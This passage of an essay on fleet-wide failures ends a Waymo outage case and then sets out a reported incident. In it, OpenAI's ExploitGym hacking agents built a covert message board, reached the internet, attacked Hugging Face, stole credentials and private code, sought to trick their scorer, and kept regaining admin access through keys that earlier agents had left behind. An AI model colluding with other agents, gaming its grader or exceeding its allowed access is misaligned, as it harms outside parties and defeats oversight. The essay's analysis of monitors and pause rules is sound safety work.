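As the outage continued and the city advised residents to stay at home, Waymo paused its service. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo does not say when it made this decision, so the switching time is unknown.

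A car has to keep driving to reach a safe place to stop. On the way, it may have to cross another dark traffic signal, possibly with help from the same overloaded workers. Car makers usually calculate the fault-tolerant time interval for one car with one fault, so they don't account for time spent waiting for a worker whom hundreds of other cars also need. A fleet can probably park more easily if the operator orders it to before the streets fill up.

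The backlog would make a good early alarm. In the example, about 50 cars would be standing still within five minutes of the power cut. An operator could automatically stop accepting new passengers once the number of waiting cars exceeds a set limit. That would reduce the number of cars on the road without stopping any of them in traffic.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models can hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a given weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability.

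In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied software to all of them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Most seem to have been looking for information about the program that scored their tasks, so they could trick it.

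According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier test, and on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it |
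| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken control of the shared server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent obtains internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
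| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about new activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably behind the attack |

### Did the agents act alike or act together?

The attackers had nearly the same model, the same kind of task and access to the same server. Nagaraj and Lee warned that a shared factor, contagion and imitation can look identical in fleet-wide totals, but in this case the agents' messages and written reasoning make it possible to partly tell them apart.

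The timing suggests that communication between agents did much to spread the attack. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part. Then one agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, and another posted instructions for doing the same. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, more than 90% joined in. Without the board, each agent would have had to find credentials and a way in by itself, and the attacks would probably have been fewer and more scattered.

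The shared model and tasks help explain why the board existed. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, it erased all the earlier messages, but by 8 July agents had created a new board. They still tended to look for one another, and the server still connected them. OpenAI later found that the internal model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Agents had also learned to set up improvised channels during training, and they shared more significant information through them as training went on.

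The tasks led agents to behave alike. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside the group. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents. A language model classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully.

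The choice of model may have mattered even among agents that could read the same messages. METR's main set of transcripts from the board contained 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model accounted for 95% of the 700 attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for 5%, which suggests that about 62% of the internal model's agents joined the attack, compared with 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have had different tasks, starting times and time limits.

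Shared training and unsolvable tasks seem to explain why so many agents were inclined to cheat, and communication explains why hundreds of them attacked the same company on the same day. METR's data cover only agents that used the board, so they don't show how many of the others would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. Researchers could test this by repeating the tasks in a closed environment, with and without a shared server.

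OpenAI has tested a different remedy. In preliminary experiments, it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that customers of its coding tool Codex use. The model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of the original level. But every agent would receive the same instructions, so a message that caused one agent to ignore them might have the same effect on many others.

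### Two weeks of warning

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and first obtained Hugging Face's internal data three days and four and a half hours later. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days after that. Responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, in OpenAI's own systems.

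*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first harm to Hugging Face, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server to exchange messages.

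OpenAI switched to its fallback in time but returned to normal operation too early. On 5 July, it took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, a little over five days before the first harm to Hugging Face. It fixed the weakness it had found, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Two days later the tests resumed, and agents soon found another way out. A rule for when to resume normal operation might have helped more than a faster alarm. For example, OpenAI could have restarted a few dozen agents first and watched them for several days.

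Nagaraj and Lee assume in their model of a fleet's risk floor that detection always comes too late to stop irreversible actions. In this case, days of preparation left visible traces before the irreversible step, so detection could have prevented it.

OpenAI has since extended its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack. In principle, that leaves plenty of time for a process that should take about an hour.

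This is a company's estimate about an incident it has already studied, so the monitors may do worse on a new one. The rule about pausing seems more valuable than the monitors, because on 27 June the staff had an alert, investigated it and still let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false. A strict rule is practical here because a false alarm wastes only some research time and computing power.

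### Too many messages for people to read

People could not keep up with the agents in this case either. Not counting files, the agents posted about 63,000 messages on the main board in five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need 175 hours to read them, or about 22 eight-hour working days. According to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, such a fleet would carry out about 80 more actions while someone spent half an hour deciding whether to stop it.

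METR's investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July, so they did not assess most of the missed warnings or OpenAI's response.

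### What stopping could still achieve

| | Waymo's cars | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for failing together | Dark signals across much of the city and one pool of remote workers | Shared training, unsolvable tasks and one server |
| Safe stop | Park at the kerb | End the runs, cancel credentials and clean up |
| Who intervened | Waymo | Hugging Face, and OpenAI six days later |
| What stopping couldn't undo | Time lost in traffic | Copies of private data |

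OpenAI can end an agent's run almost instantly, but the effects of its actions may continue. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on the shared server and used them to regain administrator access. Responders later had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 message stores that agents had been using. If an operator ends the runs without cleaning up, later agents may be able to continue what the earlier ones started.

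Waymo could see that its cars had stopped and could direct all of them itself. In the other case, Hugging Face saw the attack but could only shut the agents out of its own systems and ask another company to close a route they were using. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know about the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and took another three days to find the connection. Operators of such agents could shorten this delay by giving outsiders a contact who has the authority to stop a fleet.

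Much of the damage from a traffic jam ends when the road clears, although delaying an ambulance could cause permanent harm. After a data theft, a company can replace stolen keys, but it can't retrieve every copy of a private file. How early an operator should stop a fleet depends on whether the damage can be undone and on how much disruption stopping would cause. OpenAI could have paused its tests after the first unexplained alert without inconveniencing any customers. Waymo has to be more careful, because stopping every car at once would block the streets.
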